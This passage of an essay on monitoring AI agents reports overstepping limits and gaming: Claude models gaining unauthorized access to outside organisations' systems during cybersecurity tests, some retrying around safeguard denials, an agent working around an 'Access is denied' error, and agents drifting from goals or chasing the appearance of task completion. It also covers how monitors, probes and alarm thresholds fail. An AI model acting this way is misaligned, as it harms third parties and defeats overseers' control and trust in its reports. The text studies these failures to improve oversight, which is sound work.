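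Operators may not need a language model to monitor an agent if they can write its goal as a rule. Dubey wrote checks that recompute an agent's stated total from its tool results and confirm that it made every required call. The checks caught 96% of failures and raised no false alarms on 63 sound runs, while the behavioural monitor caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms on 17% of sound runs. On 120 later runs, the unchanged checks caught 93% of failures, again with no false alarms. The shop could calculate the days between purchase and fault before each payment. Such checks are harder to write for a request like "make this report clearer".

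A language model that reads the whole run can handle less precise goals. In one of Dubey's data sets, a model judge caught all 21 changes of goal but only 18% of cases where the agent had taken in corrupted material. The behavioural monitor caught all of the corruption cases, which is a good reason to use both.

### Tests of goal drift over long tasks

In research on language-model agents, goal drift usually means that an agent gradually departs from a goal stated in its instructions. This differs from a broken proxy, where the agent may have had the wrong goal from the start. But one standard test for goal drift creates a situation close to a breakdown in the correlation between a proxy and the intended goal.

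Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage a simulated investment fund. The agents' final goal was to minimise the portfolio companies' carbon emissions, but they had instructions to pursue profit first, until the fund reached a certain size. Profit served the final goal up to that known point and then conflicted with it. Unlike agents that learned a proxy goal in training, these agents had instructions to change course, and their habit of pursuing profit came only from earlier in the run.

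GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only slightly even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. Agents generally drifted more by failing to sell their old high-emission stocks than by buying the wrong new ones. The researchers measured drift through inaction as

(share of the final portfolio in high-emission stocks) − (the same share in a baseline run)

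counting negative values as zero. A monitor that looked only at purchases could miss this kind of drift, because the error is a sale that never happened. It should also check the state the agent leaves behind, such as the contents of the portfolio.

Newer models drift less, but they can inherit drift from another agent. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no drift over 30 steps, despite messages urging them towards another goal. But when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, many continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. Operators should therefore check a run again when one agent hands it to another, even if the new agent passed its own tests.

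Early compliance is also weak evidence that an agent will keep complying. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a rule to follow throughout. In one experiment, the rule told the agent to save time by skipping a repeated security check, while comments in the code argued for the check. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first but broke it in every run by the ninth task. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it showed little drift.

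Some operators might welcome the extra security check. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that there is no general criterion for goal drift, partly because useful adaptation can look similar. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) adds that a single drift score can combine different faults. The goal may be missing from the agent's later context, or it may still be there but attached to the wrong object. Restoring a missing goal would help with the first fault but might not help with the second. It also might not help an agent that can read the intended goal but learned to pursue a proxy.

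### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

OpenAI uses a language model to monitor the coding agents its staff use. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the system described in March used GPT-5.4 Thinking to review each run within 30 minutes after it ended. The monitor had the full conversation, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool results. It labeled suspicious runs by category and severity and passed them to people for review.

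Over five months, the system covered tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which is meant for serious misalignment such as coherent scheming. At that rate, people can review every moderate alert, but the count does not measure how many failures the monitor missed, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet measure this confidently. The monitor did flag every case that employees had reported independently, but employees are less likely to notice when an agent competently completes the wrong task.

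Human reviewers sometimes found a cause outside the agent. One agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried to get around the restriction before complying. OpenAI concluded that its own instructions had encouraged the attempt and rewrote them, which made similar incidents less frequent but did not eliminate them.

A researcher who worked on the monitoring wrote that the main type of misalignment seen was an obsession with completing the task or appearing to complete it. Apparent completion is a plausible proxy for real completion, since the two usually occur together in training. But the remark does not show how the agents acquired the tendency. Training may have rewarded false claims of completion directly, in which case the cause would be a misspecified reward rather than goal misgeneralization.

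The monitor may have learned the same proxy as the agent and may therefore treat a confident completion message as success. The researcher said OpenAI also checks runs with other monitors, including older models, but these could share the proxy too.

OpenAI has since changed the system. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, October 2026) describes a sequence of activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI had said the earlier system covered more than 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise in which outside researchers made their own estimate of the share of agent activity that system monitored.

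Watching agents at work can reveal failures that earlier tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure. OpenAI paused access and used what it learned to build new tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats deployment monitoring as one method alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits, each with its own gaps.

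### When is stated reasoning informative?

Stated reasoning is most likely to expose a broken proxy when the agent explains its choice in a case where the proxy and the goal differ. If the refund agent writes "an explanation won't satisfy her, so I'll issue the refund" and never mentions the order date, a reader who knows the policy can spot the problem before the refund is paid. The reader learns nothing beyond the action itself if the agent writes only "processing the refund". The agent might also mention the date without having used it in the decision, which a canary with a changed date could reveal.

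Reasoning can also help distinguish a deliberate choice from a mistake when the actions alone look the same. Saebo and colleagues used a text search to find code that broke the rule, and a language model to look for signs that the agent had meant to break it. In runs with comments in favor of the security check, the search found that GPT-5 mini broke the rule, and the language model found signs that it did so deliberately. In some other runs without such comments, the search found violations but the language model found no sign that the agents had meant to break the rule, so they may simply have failed to follow it.

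An agent that misstates its goal is worth investigating, but one that states it correctly may still be failing to pursue it. Arike and colleagues asked agents at the end of each run what goal they were following, and the models that drifted most also named the wrong goal most often. But Menon and colleagues found that several newer models correctly identified the goal and still failed to pursue it. These models put new money into stocks that fit the goal but kept the stocks they already held that didn't.

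These findings may not hold as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two abilities that could make written reasoning less informative: solving problems without writing out the steps, and controlling what the written steps contain. Better pretraining and some architecture changes increased the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase the second. Both abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but OpenAI concludes that more capable models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning. The first ability may matter more for detecting a broken proxy, because an agent that has handled thousands of similar refunds may not need to write out its reasoning to decide the next one.

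Training can also make the reasoning less trustworthy. Kumar and colleagues recommend never training an agent against its monitor, because the agent could learn to avoid alarms without behaving better. Operators can check how much the reasoning still helps a judge by giving it the same labelled runs with and without the reasoning. If the judge does no better with the reasoning, they should rely on actions and outcomes, and repeat the comparison when the model changes.

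## When is an alarm reliable enough to act on?

For most of the monitors described so far, the reported result is an AUROC or a detection rate at a chosen false-alarm rate. But an operator who receives an alarm needs to know the chance that it is right, which depends heavily on how rare breakdowns are.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an agent handles 100,000 tasks and a breakdown affects 100 of them. The monitor catches 64% of the affected tasks and raises false alarms on 5% of the 99,900 unaffected ones. That makes 64 true alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only about 1.3% of its alarms are correct.

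The share of alarms that are right is called precision. If a breakdown affects a share π of tasks, and the monitor has detection rate d and false-alarm rate p, then

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)p)

Better detection would barely help here, because even if the monitor caught all 100 affected tasks, only 2% of its alarms would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct at the original detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.064%.

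Even when an alarm's precision is only 1.3%, a flagged task is about 13 times as likely to be affected as one picked at random. That may justify a quick automatic check, but if a person spent five minutes on each alarm, reviewing them all would take more than 420 hours. A monitor that can't distinguish the agent's failures from its successes would catch 5 of the 100 affected tasks by chance, and its alarms would be right 0.1% of the time, no better than picking tasks at random. A run monitor could perform this badly on an agent that has always followed a proxy.

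Published tests often hide how many alarms would be false in deployment, because they contain so many bad cases. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, reviewed eleven evaluations of monitors for compromised or anomalous agents. Bad cases made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied that share. One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879. If attackers hijacked 2% of sessions, 7.6% of its alarms would be right, or about 12 false alarms for every true one. If they hijacked 0.1% of sessions, 0.4% of its alarms would be right.

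*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives similar figures for ordinary task failure. Its combined detector catches 63% of failures and falsely flags 10% of successful runs. Nearly all its alarms were correct in the test, where 87% of runs had failed, but only 25% would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did. The paper recommends choosing the threshold by how many alarms the staff can handle.

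Large deployments need very low false-alarm rates. OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents raised roughly 1,000 moderate alerts. Even if all of them had been false, there would have been fewer than one false alert per 10,000 runs. A 5% false-alarm rate would have produced at least 500,000.

The total number of alarms can reveal a breakdown even when no single alarm is convincing. In the example, the operator would expect about 5,000 alarms with no breakdown, typically give or take about 70 by chance. A breakdown affecting 1,000 tasks would add about 590 alarms, which would stand out. One affecting 100 tasks would add only about 59, too few to distinguish from chance variation. This method also requires a steady false-alarm rate, which the operator may not have.

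### Repeated checks on one task

Many monitors score every step of a task, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. The formula for canaries applies here too. If the false-alarm rate per check is p, the chance of at least one false alarm in n independent checks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A false-alarm rate of 5% per check becomes 23% over five checks and 40% over ten. If the monitor in the example had that rate and checked each task ten times, it would raise false alarms on about 40,000 sound tasks.

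Checks on the same task are rarely independent. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that if each of n checks has a false-alarm rate of p, the share of tasks with at least one false alarm can lie anywhere between p and np (capped at 100%). Ten checks at 5% each could produce false alarms on 5% of tasks if the same tasks triggered every check, or on 50% if no task triggered more than one.

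*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) measured how false alarms add up over an episode, using a probe meant to detect when an agent is about to reveal a secret to another agent. The threshold allowed alarms on 5% of ordinary calls to the model. If alarms had been independent, 69% of benign episodes would have had at least one. Because alarms clustered, the actual figure was 59%, so halting at any alarm would still have stopped most benign episodes. The probe caught 82% of the calls that leaked the secret, but only 24% of the calls it flagged were leaks.

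Setting the threshold on whole tasks, as Dubey does, is a better approach because it accounts for clustering automatically.

### Why a 5% limit needs 59 sound cases

An operator can't establish a 5% false-alarm rate from a dozen sound cases. The smallest sufficient number follows from a short argument:

1. Score m independent sound cases and use the highest score as the threshold, so that only a higher score raises an alarm.
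2. Let t be the score that exactly 5% of all sound cases exceed. The threshold is too low only if all m cases scored below t.
3. The probability of this is 0.95ᵐ.
4. For 95% confidence, the probability must be at most 5%. It is 5.1% with 58 cases and 4.8% with 59.

For a false-alarm limit α and an accepted risk of error δ, the number of cases m must be at least log δ / log(1 − α). With δ = 0.05, a 10% limit requires 29 cases. A limit of 0.064%, the rate at which half the alarms in the example would be right, requires about 4,700.

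With 59 cases, the threshold will usually be higher than necessary, so the monitor will miss more breakdowns. A larger sample allows a lower threshold. With 100 cases, Gao could use the second-highest score and still certify the 5% limit.

Coarse scores can make a limit on false alarms unusable. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested monitors that rate the suspiciousness of an agent's steps from 0 to 100. One language model, rating its own steps, gave the top score to 1.03% of the sound ones. Even flagging only the steps with the top score would exceed a 1% limit on false alarms, so the monitor could meet that limit only by never raising an alarm.

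The calculation also assumes that the sound cases are independent and resemble those the agent will meet later. Ten attempts at one task aren't independent, so they don't count as ten cases. The second assumption may fail during a breakdown, because the change in the agent's situations that causes the breakdown may also change the sound cases. The certified limit would then be invalid when the operator needs it.

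### High AUROC, poor alarms

Gao tested whether monitors could recognise high-stakes requests and predict whether a model would refuse a request, whether an agent would carry out an attacker's planted instructions, and whether a browser agent would fail its task. None of these four settings involved a broken proxy. Some monitors read only text, some read only activations, and some combined the two. Gao fixed the thresholds before the test, using separate sound cases.

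| Setting and monitor | AUROC | Caught at 5% limit | Caught at 10% limit | Actual false-alarm rate at 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests, combined | 0.957 | 64.2% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Refusals, combined | 0.935 | 71.9% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| Planted instructions, average activations | 0.922 | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |
| Planted instructions, last-token activations | 0.803 | 5.3% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
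| Planted instructions, combined | 0.799 | 2.6% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| Browser failures, last-token activations | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold | None measured |

The 64% detection rate in the earlier example matches the first row. That monitor's actual false-alarm rate at the 5% limit was only 0.7%, which would raise the precision in the example to about 9%. In the browser setting, Gao had only 23 independent sound cases, too few to certify even a 10% limit. The monitor therefore raised no alarms, which a dashboard might have reported as a false-alarm rate of zero.

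One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 bad cases with its threshold set to flag at most 5% of sound cases. This can happen because AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that raise too many false alarms to be usable. Suppose 94% of sound cases score below every bad case, and the other 6% score above every bad case. The AUROC is 0.94, but any threshold that flags at most 5% of sound cases must be above every bad case's score, so the monitor catches nothing.

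Two monitors in the planted-instructions setting had a different problem. Their thresholds came from 100 sound cases, enough to certify a 10% limit on false alarms, but their false-alarm rates on 75 new sound cases were 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao calculates that if all the cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of a rate of 18.7% or more would have been under 0.2%. The new cases came from the same benchmark but involved different user tasks, which apparently changed the scores.

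These results come from a small test, with 38 bad cases rather than the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance. Each case grouped ten attempts at the same task. At the 5% limit, the text monitor caught 5% of bad cases, but it caught 36% when Gao reanalysed the data with one attempt per case. I wouldn't take the exact rates as typical of agent monitors, but the results are a good reason to measure false alarms again on new tasks.

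Operators should also compare monitors at the threshold they plan to use. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a monitor to perform well at low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% false-alarm limit it caught more refusals and raised fewer false alarms. A similar attempt for the 5% limit made detection worse.

False-alarm limits can hold up much better. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that reads a model's activations at every token to detect requests for, or help with, cyberattacks. Its thresholds were set on 3,846 whole, harmless conversations, with a false-alarm limit of 5%. The actual rate was 5.44% on test conversations, 5.73% on harmless security questions from another benchmark, and 0.56% on 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, some of them about a million tokens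 long. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in the main test.

Even so, the false-alarm rate, which was meant to stay within 1%, reached 2.0% on the harmless security questions. An operator who had planned for 1,000 false alarms a month would get 2,000. The probe's success also depended on over a million labelled passages, and nobody has a comparable collection of examples of broken proxies.

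### Longer inputs in production

Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) shows how a monitor can pass its tests and then fail on real inputs. The researchers trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and used short prompts to set all the thresholds. They then tested the probes on prompts padded with computer code, many of them hundreds of thousands of tokens long.

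A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99.1% of the long attacks, because a short harmful request barely changes the average over a long prompt. A probe that relied on the highest-scoring tokens missed none, but it flagged 82.1% of ordinary long prompts. Every extra token is another chance of a high score, which is the same problem that arises with repeated checks.

Kramár and colleagues got better results by averaging the probe's scores over windows of ten tokens and taking the highest average. This probe missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of ordinary long prompts. Training a different probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

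Because attacks are rare, the researchers chose a threshold by counting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Their work informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini, but the selected probe still missed 42% of attacks that the researchers had disguised as part of a story.

*Latent Undertow* (2026) found that ordinary typos could break probes that read activations at a single token. The disturbance faded within a few tokens, so reading slightly later in the text fixed the problem. An operator testing a monitor for a refund agent should therefore include long conversations and messages with typos.

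### When the model changes

A probe can also become unreliable when the model it monitors changes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two language models, updated the models and retested the unchanged probes. The probes were designed to detect harmful requests, high-stakes requests, personal information, and unsafe requests among similar safe ones. The experiment covered 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer and update.

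Duan counted a fall of at least 0.05 in AUROC as a large drop. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it needs fewer computing resources to run, caused large drops in about 2% of combinations. Fine-tuning caused them in 43% to 54%, depending on the method. About one in seven probes on fine-tuned models fell below an AUROC of 0.70.

Across all updates, probes for personal information had large drops in 57% of combinations, compared with 8% for probes that separated unsafe requests from similar safe ones. A small drop in AUROC could also come with a larger loss in detection at a practical threshold. For high-stakes requests, the median fall in AUROC was only 0.014, but the median detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by nearly 12 percentage points.

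Probes retrained on the updated models recovered almost all the lost performance. The information was still there, but in a different direction in the activations. This suggested a repair that needs no labels:

1. Run the old and new models on the same prompts and record both sets of activations.
2. Fit a map that turns the new activations into approximations of the old ones.
3. Apply the map to new activations in service, then run the original probe on the result.

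In a separate test, 111 of 216 combinations needed repair, and this method repaired all of them. A combination counted as repaired if it recovered at least half the lost AUROC or got back above 0.70, which is a fairly lenient standard. But the personal-information probes, which had degraded most, returned almost exactly to their original performance.

I would be more cautious about using this repair on a probe for the agent's goal. Duan's labels described the prompts, so the right answers stayed the same when the model changed. But fine-tuning can change an agent's goal, and a map that makes the new activations resemble the old ones might remove the difference the probe should detect. Retesting the probe on distinguishing cases would help check for this.

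Some technical changes need less attention. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) varied the numerical precision and the number of inputs a model processed together. When the text was identical, only 0.076% of the probes' verdicts changed. But rounding differences sometimes led the model to write different text, and then 12.9% of verdicts changed. Many of these changes did not show up in overall accuracy because errors in one direction cancelled errors in the other.

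### Combining monitors

A second monitor can make alarms more reliable if its errors differ from the first one's. Suppose the operator in the earlier example adds a monitor that also catches 64% of affected tasks with a 5% false-alarm rate, and the two monitors' errors are independent.

| Rule for raising an alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 64 | 4,995 | 1.3% |
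| Either monitor | 87 | 9,740 | 0.9% |
| Both monitors | 41 | 250 | 14% |

Requiring both monitors to raise an alarm before acting improves precision but misses more affected tasks, and acting on an alarm from either has the opposite effect. Combining the monitors would change nothing if both made exactly the same errors.

Gao found that combining a text monitor with an activation monitor helped in one setting but not in another. At the 5% limit, the text monitor caught 37.8% of high-stakes requests, the activation monitor caught 50.0%, and the two combined caught 64.2%. With planted instructions, the combined monitor made the same decision as the text monitor on every bad case at the 10% limit, so adding activations caught nothing new.

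Monitors that disagree with each other don't necessarily work well together. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) notes that weak monitors may disagree simply because they make more mistakes, and cites work in which a diverse group did not consistently beat a much stronger single monitor. Combining monitors can even make alarms less reliable. In a study of detectors for AI-generated images, *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) found that a group of detectors had 9.4 times the false-alarm rate of one of its members. If 1% of images were AI-generated, that member's alarms would be right 57% of the time, and the group's alarms only 13%.

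Monitors can also work in sequence, with one that uses little compute selecting cases for one that uses more. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes Anthropic's safeguards against misuse, explains that the first stage can then flag more cases, because a flag leads to another check instead of a refusal. Kramár and colleagues similarly used a probe to classify clear cases and pass uncertain ones to a language model. Passing on about 8% of prompts gave a lower error rate than using the probe or the language model alone, although the uncertainty in this result was large.

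Suppose the first stage catches 90 of the 100 affected tasks and flags 10% of the sound ones. If the second stage confirms 90% of the affected tasks it receives and wrongly confirms 1% of the sound ones, the operator gets 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones. The operator has to measure that 1% rate on tasks the first stage flagged, because those are probably harder to judge than ordinary tasks. The second stage has to be good at rejecting false alarms. *AgentForesight* (2026) found that general-purpose language models looking for early signs of failure raised false alarms on 43% to 98% of sound agent runs, compared with 2.4% for a model trained for the job. In Raghav's experiment, adding a text check after the probe did not solve the false-alarm problem.

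When a proxy breaks, monitors that rely on the same correlation may all fail together. Suppose a run monitor, a language-model judge and a count of complaints all use customer satisfaction as evidence that the refund agent did its job. If the agent pays an invalid claim, the customer is satisfied and none of them raises an alarm. Calculating the days between purchase and fault would help more than adding another measure of customer satisfaction.

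## What should happen to the task when an alarm is raised?

Whether to act on an alarm that is right only 1.3% of the time, like the one in the previous section, depends on how much harm a breakdown would do and how burdensome the response would be.

### A rule for stopping

Let p be the chance that the alarm is right, H the harm that stopping would prevent if it is right, and C the cost of stopping a sound task. Stopping prevents an expected harm of pH and wastes an expected (1 − p)C. It is therefore worthwhile when pH > (1 − p)C, or

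p > C / (H + C)

If a breakdown would do 50 times as much harm as a needless stop, then H = 50 and C = 1, and the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. An alarm that is right 1.3% of the time is just below that threshold.

The alarm can still justify a second check. Dubey measured a language-model judge that caught 55% of failed runs and wrongly flagged 5% of sound ones. If the judge's errors were independent of the first monitor's, it would confirm about 35 of the 64 true alarms in the example and 260 of the 4,995 false ones. A confirmed alarm would be right 12% of the time, well above the threshold. On these figures, the second check is worth having if it costs less than about 30% of the cost of a needless stop.

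H includes only the harm that a stop can still prevent, so it may be close to zero if the alarm sounds after the refund has gone out. H is also smaller if the agent would have corrected itself. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia et al., 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents that operate computers and websites. The agents corrected 725 of them without help (55% in desktop tasks and 33% in web tasks), often within a few steps. If agents would correct the problem themselves in about half of all true alarms, the threshold for stopping would double to about 4%.

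However, this discount probably doesn't apply to a broken proxy. An agent that types into the wrong field can see that the page hasn't responded as expected, but the refund agent sees a satisfied customer, so nothing prompts it to reconsider.

### Between continuing and stopping

The rule also applies to milder responses, each with its own H and C. Suppose the shop responds to an alarm by requiring approval for large refunds for the rest of the day. If this would prevent 40 of the 50 units of harm when the alarm is true and cause 0.2 units when it is false, the threshold is 0.5%, so an alarm with a 1.3% chance of being true justifies it.

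| Response | What it needs in order to work | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Second check | Evidence that the first monitor did not use | Calculate the days between purchase and fault |
| Asking a person | Someone with time to answer, the original records and a safe way to wait | An employee reads the order and the policy before the agent's summary |
| Narrower permissions | Tools that enforce the limit whatever the agent tries | The payment tool rejects large refunds without approval |
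| Undoing recent steps | A saved earlier state and steps that can be reversed | Cancel a refund that the bank has not yet processed |
| Fallback | Another method that does not rely on the same proxy | Employees decide the claim |
| Stopping | A stop command that works and a safe state to stop in | Hold the payment and tell the customer that the decision will take longer |

An older version of the same agent is a poor fallback if it learned from the same cases, since it may rely on the same proxy. A fixed rule about dates would be less capable in general but safer here.

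The response also has to cover more than the task that triggered the alarm. If the refund agent is following customer satisfaction, it will make the same mistake with the next insistent customer whose claim is invalid. The shop could send every claim with a fault after 30 days to its employees and let the agent handle the rest. This costs less than suspending the agent, but it protects the shop only if the shop has correctly identified the proxy the agent is following.

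Some alarms indicate a hard task rather than a run that is going wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a predictor that reached an AUROC of 0.841 on software-repair tasks using only facts known before the agent started. Undoing recent steps would do little for a hard task, so giving it to a stronger model or a person would make more sense.

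### Rolling back and trying again

Dubey tested rollback on an agent that had to gather facts with tools and report a total. Exact checks flagged wrong results in 55 of 120 runs. For each flagged run, Dubey restored the conversation to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, then let the agent continue under different conditions.

The agent recovered in 16% of cases when it tried again, and in 45% when Dubey also told it which check had failed. Both groups restarted from the same rollback point, so the extra information explains the difference. A general instruction to re-check the work led to recovery in 36% of cases, as did a message that included the check's findings, although 26 of the 55 messages contained the correct total. Only the 45% result remained statistically significant after a correction for testing five methods.

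With that method, success across all 120 runs rose from 52% to 73%, with about one extra model call per run. The checks had flagged no correct runs, so the method could not make a correct run fail. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag some correct runs, and the method could then make them fail.

Retrying the task probably won't help if the agent learned the wrong goal in training. In a separate test of 25 runs, Dubey injected five kinds of fault, and retries fixed only goal drift, in four of five cases. But Dubey introduced that drift during the run rather than through training. If the shop restored the refund agent's conversation to just before the payment and let it try again, the same network would read the same insistent message and probably pay again.

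Telling the agent which check failed might work better. An agent that has misgeneralized is still capable of achieving the intended goal, so a message that the claim failed the date check might be enough to make it refuse the claim. Dubey's experiments did not test this. Even if it worked, it would correct one decision without changing the agent's goal.

### Accurate alarms that lowered success

Acting on an accurate alarm can make an agent perform worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, the "critic", to predict whether an agent would fail, and it achieved an AUROC of 0.94. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it retry, or left the action in place and added a warning.

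On 100 questions that required several steps of research, these interventions cut the success rate of an agent built on the model MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to between 35% and 39%. An agent built on Qwen-3-8B lost 2 to 7 percentage points, and one built on GLM-4.7 lost 0 to 4.

The explanation is that an intervention can rescue a failing run but can also spoil a good one. Let f be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it spoils. Then

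change in success rate = fr − (1 − f)d

which is positive only when f > d/(r + d). The condition looks like the stopping rule, but f is the failure rate across all tasks, not the chance that a particular alarm is right.

In a simulation of household tasks, a pilot with Qwen-3-8B gave r ≈ 12% and d ≈ 56%, so intervening would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, and in the full test one form of intervention raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%. Vasudev and colleagues sensibly recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before turning on such a system. But an agent that fails 89% of the time succeeds on only five or six tasks out of 50, so an estimate of d from a single pass would be very rough.

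A better critic would not have solved the problem. On the research questions, the Qwen agent succeeded 57% of the time when left alone, 51% with the critic, and 49% when the system intervened equally often but at random. Even intervening only in runs that were certain to fail would have gained at most 4 to 8 points. Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was already on course to succeed.

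Dubey's results may have been better because the alarms were exact and the agent learned which check had failed. The two studies also used different tasks and models, so comparing them does not show which difference was responsible. In both studies, the task went back to the same agent after an alarm, so the losses that Vasudev and colleagues found are weak evidence of what happens when a person takes over.

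### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping can itself cause harm, which increases C. An automated vehicle whose sensors are no longer reliable shouldn't just stop in its lane on a motorway, because a stationary car there is a hazard. Designers therefore give such vehicles a minimal-risk manoeuvre, a planned way to reach a safer state, such as slowing down and pulling onto the hard shoulder. The manoeuvre needs working brakes, steering and some sensing, so it must not depend on the part that has failed.

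Suppose H is 50 and the harm from stopping in the lane is 25. The car should stop only if the alarm is at least 33% likely to be right. If the harm from pulling over is 2, the threshold falls to about 4%. A good fallback therefore makes a weak monitor more useful, because the operator can act on less certain alarms.

Switching off a hospital's X-ray classifier could delay treatment if radiologists use it to decide which images to read first. If the hospital suspects that the classifier relies on chest drains, it could still use the classifier to move suspicious images up the queue while radiologists read every image, including those the classifier labels normal.

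### Anthropic's response to its 2026 incidents

Anthropic has described its response to a series of failures in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the test instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began a review of 141,006 test runs on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. The same day, Anthropic found runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. It identified three incidents the next day. Halting the evaluations before identifying the incidents fits the stopping rule, since delaying some tests does far less harm than another intrusion.

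The pause later extended to training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and kept some closed until people could review them. Before it resumed its internal cybersecurity evaluations, it added a classifier that blocks attempts to leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to verify the network isolation before every evaluation and to confirm that each task has a solution. The testers should write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no access may be false.

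Alerting a person is not enough if that person dismisses the alert. In earlier checks of training environments, some of Anthropic's reviewers wrongly treated automated flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in use longer.

The first review of the test runs was also incomplete. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident in runs that the review had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found no other cases of similar severity.

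In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abort, but the stop command failed because of a configuration error. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it gained access to an outside organisation's system. Operators should therefore test the stop command as they would any other safeguard.

Anthropic also replayed the first three incidents through a safeguard from its coding product. The safeguard denies a dangerous action, tells the agent why and lets it continue, but asks the user to decide after three denials in a row. It would have denied 66% of the actions by Claude Mythos 5, 55% of those by Claude Opus 4.7 and only 7% of those by a research model. In a small number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally left the real target alone after a denial, while Mythos 5 often tried to get around the denial. Denying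 single actions is therefore a weak response unless repeated attempts lead to a full stop or a human decision.

A second check can also repeat the agent's mistake. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not. The reasoning described the setting as simulated, which led the monitor to classify the actions as harmless. But in the research model's case, the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not described the harm. Running such a check both with and without the reasoning would be safer.

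### Did an assumption from training break?

Many of Claude's training environments are simulations, so assuming that nothing is real would usually have been correct in training, but it was wrong in these incidents. Anthropic suggests that its models may be biased towards this assumption when they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that the setting was simulated.

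This resembles a broken proxy, as if the models had inferred "it will do no harm" from "it looks like an exercise". But Anthropic found no definitive root cause, and the behaviour became less common as training went on. The test instructions also gave the models false information, which could have misled them even if they had learned no bias.

A mistaken belief that the environment was simulated also doesn't explain all of the behaviour. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that it had permission. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acted much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute. In its simulated replications, the model frequently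 attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A broken training-time assumption could plausibly have contributed to the incidents, but these accounts do not establish it as the cause.

Anthropic changed its diagnosis within six weeks. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had accepted harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The halt in July did not depend on either diagnosis, which is a good reason to choose a first response that works whatever the cause.

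### Training agents to be cautious

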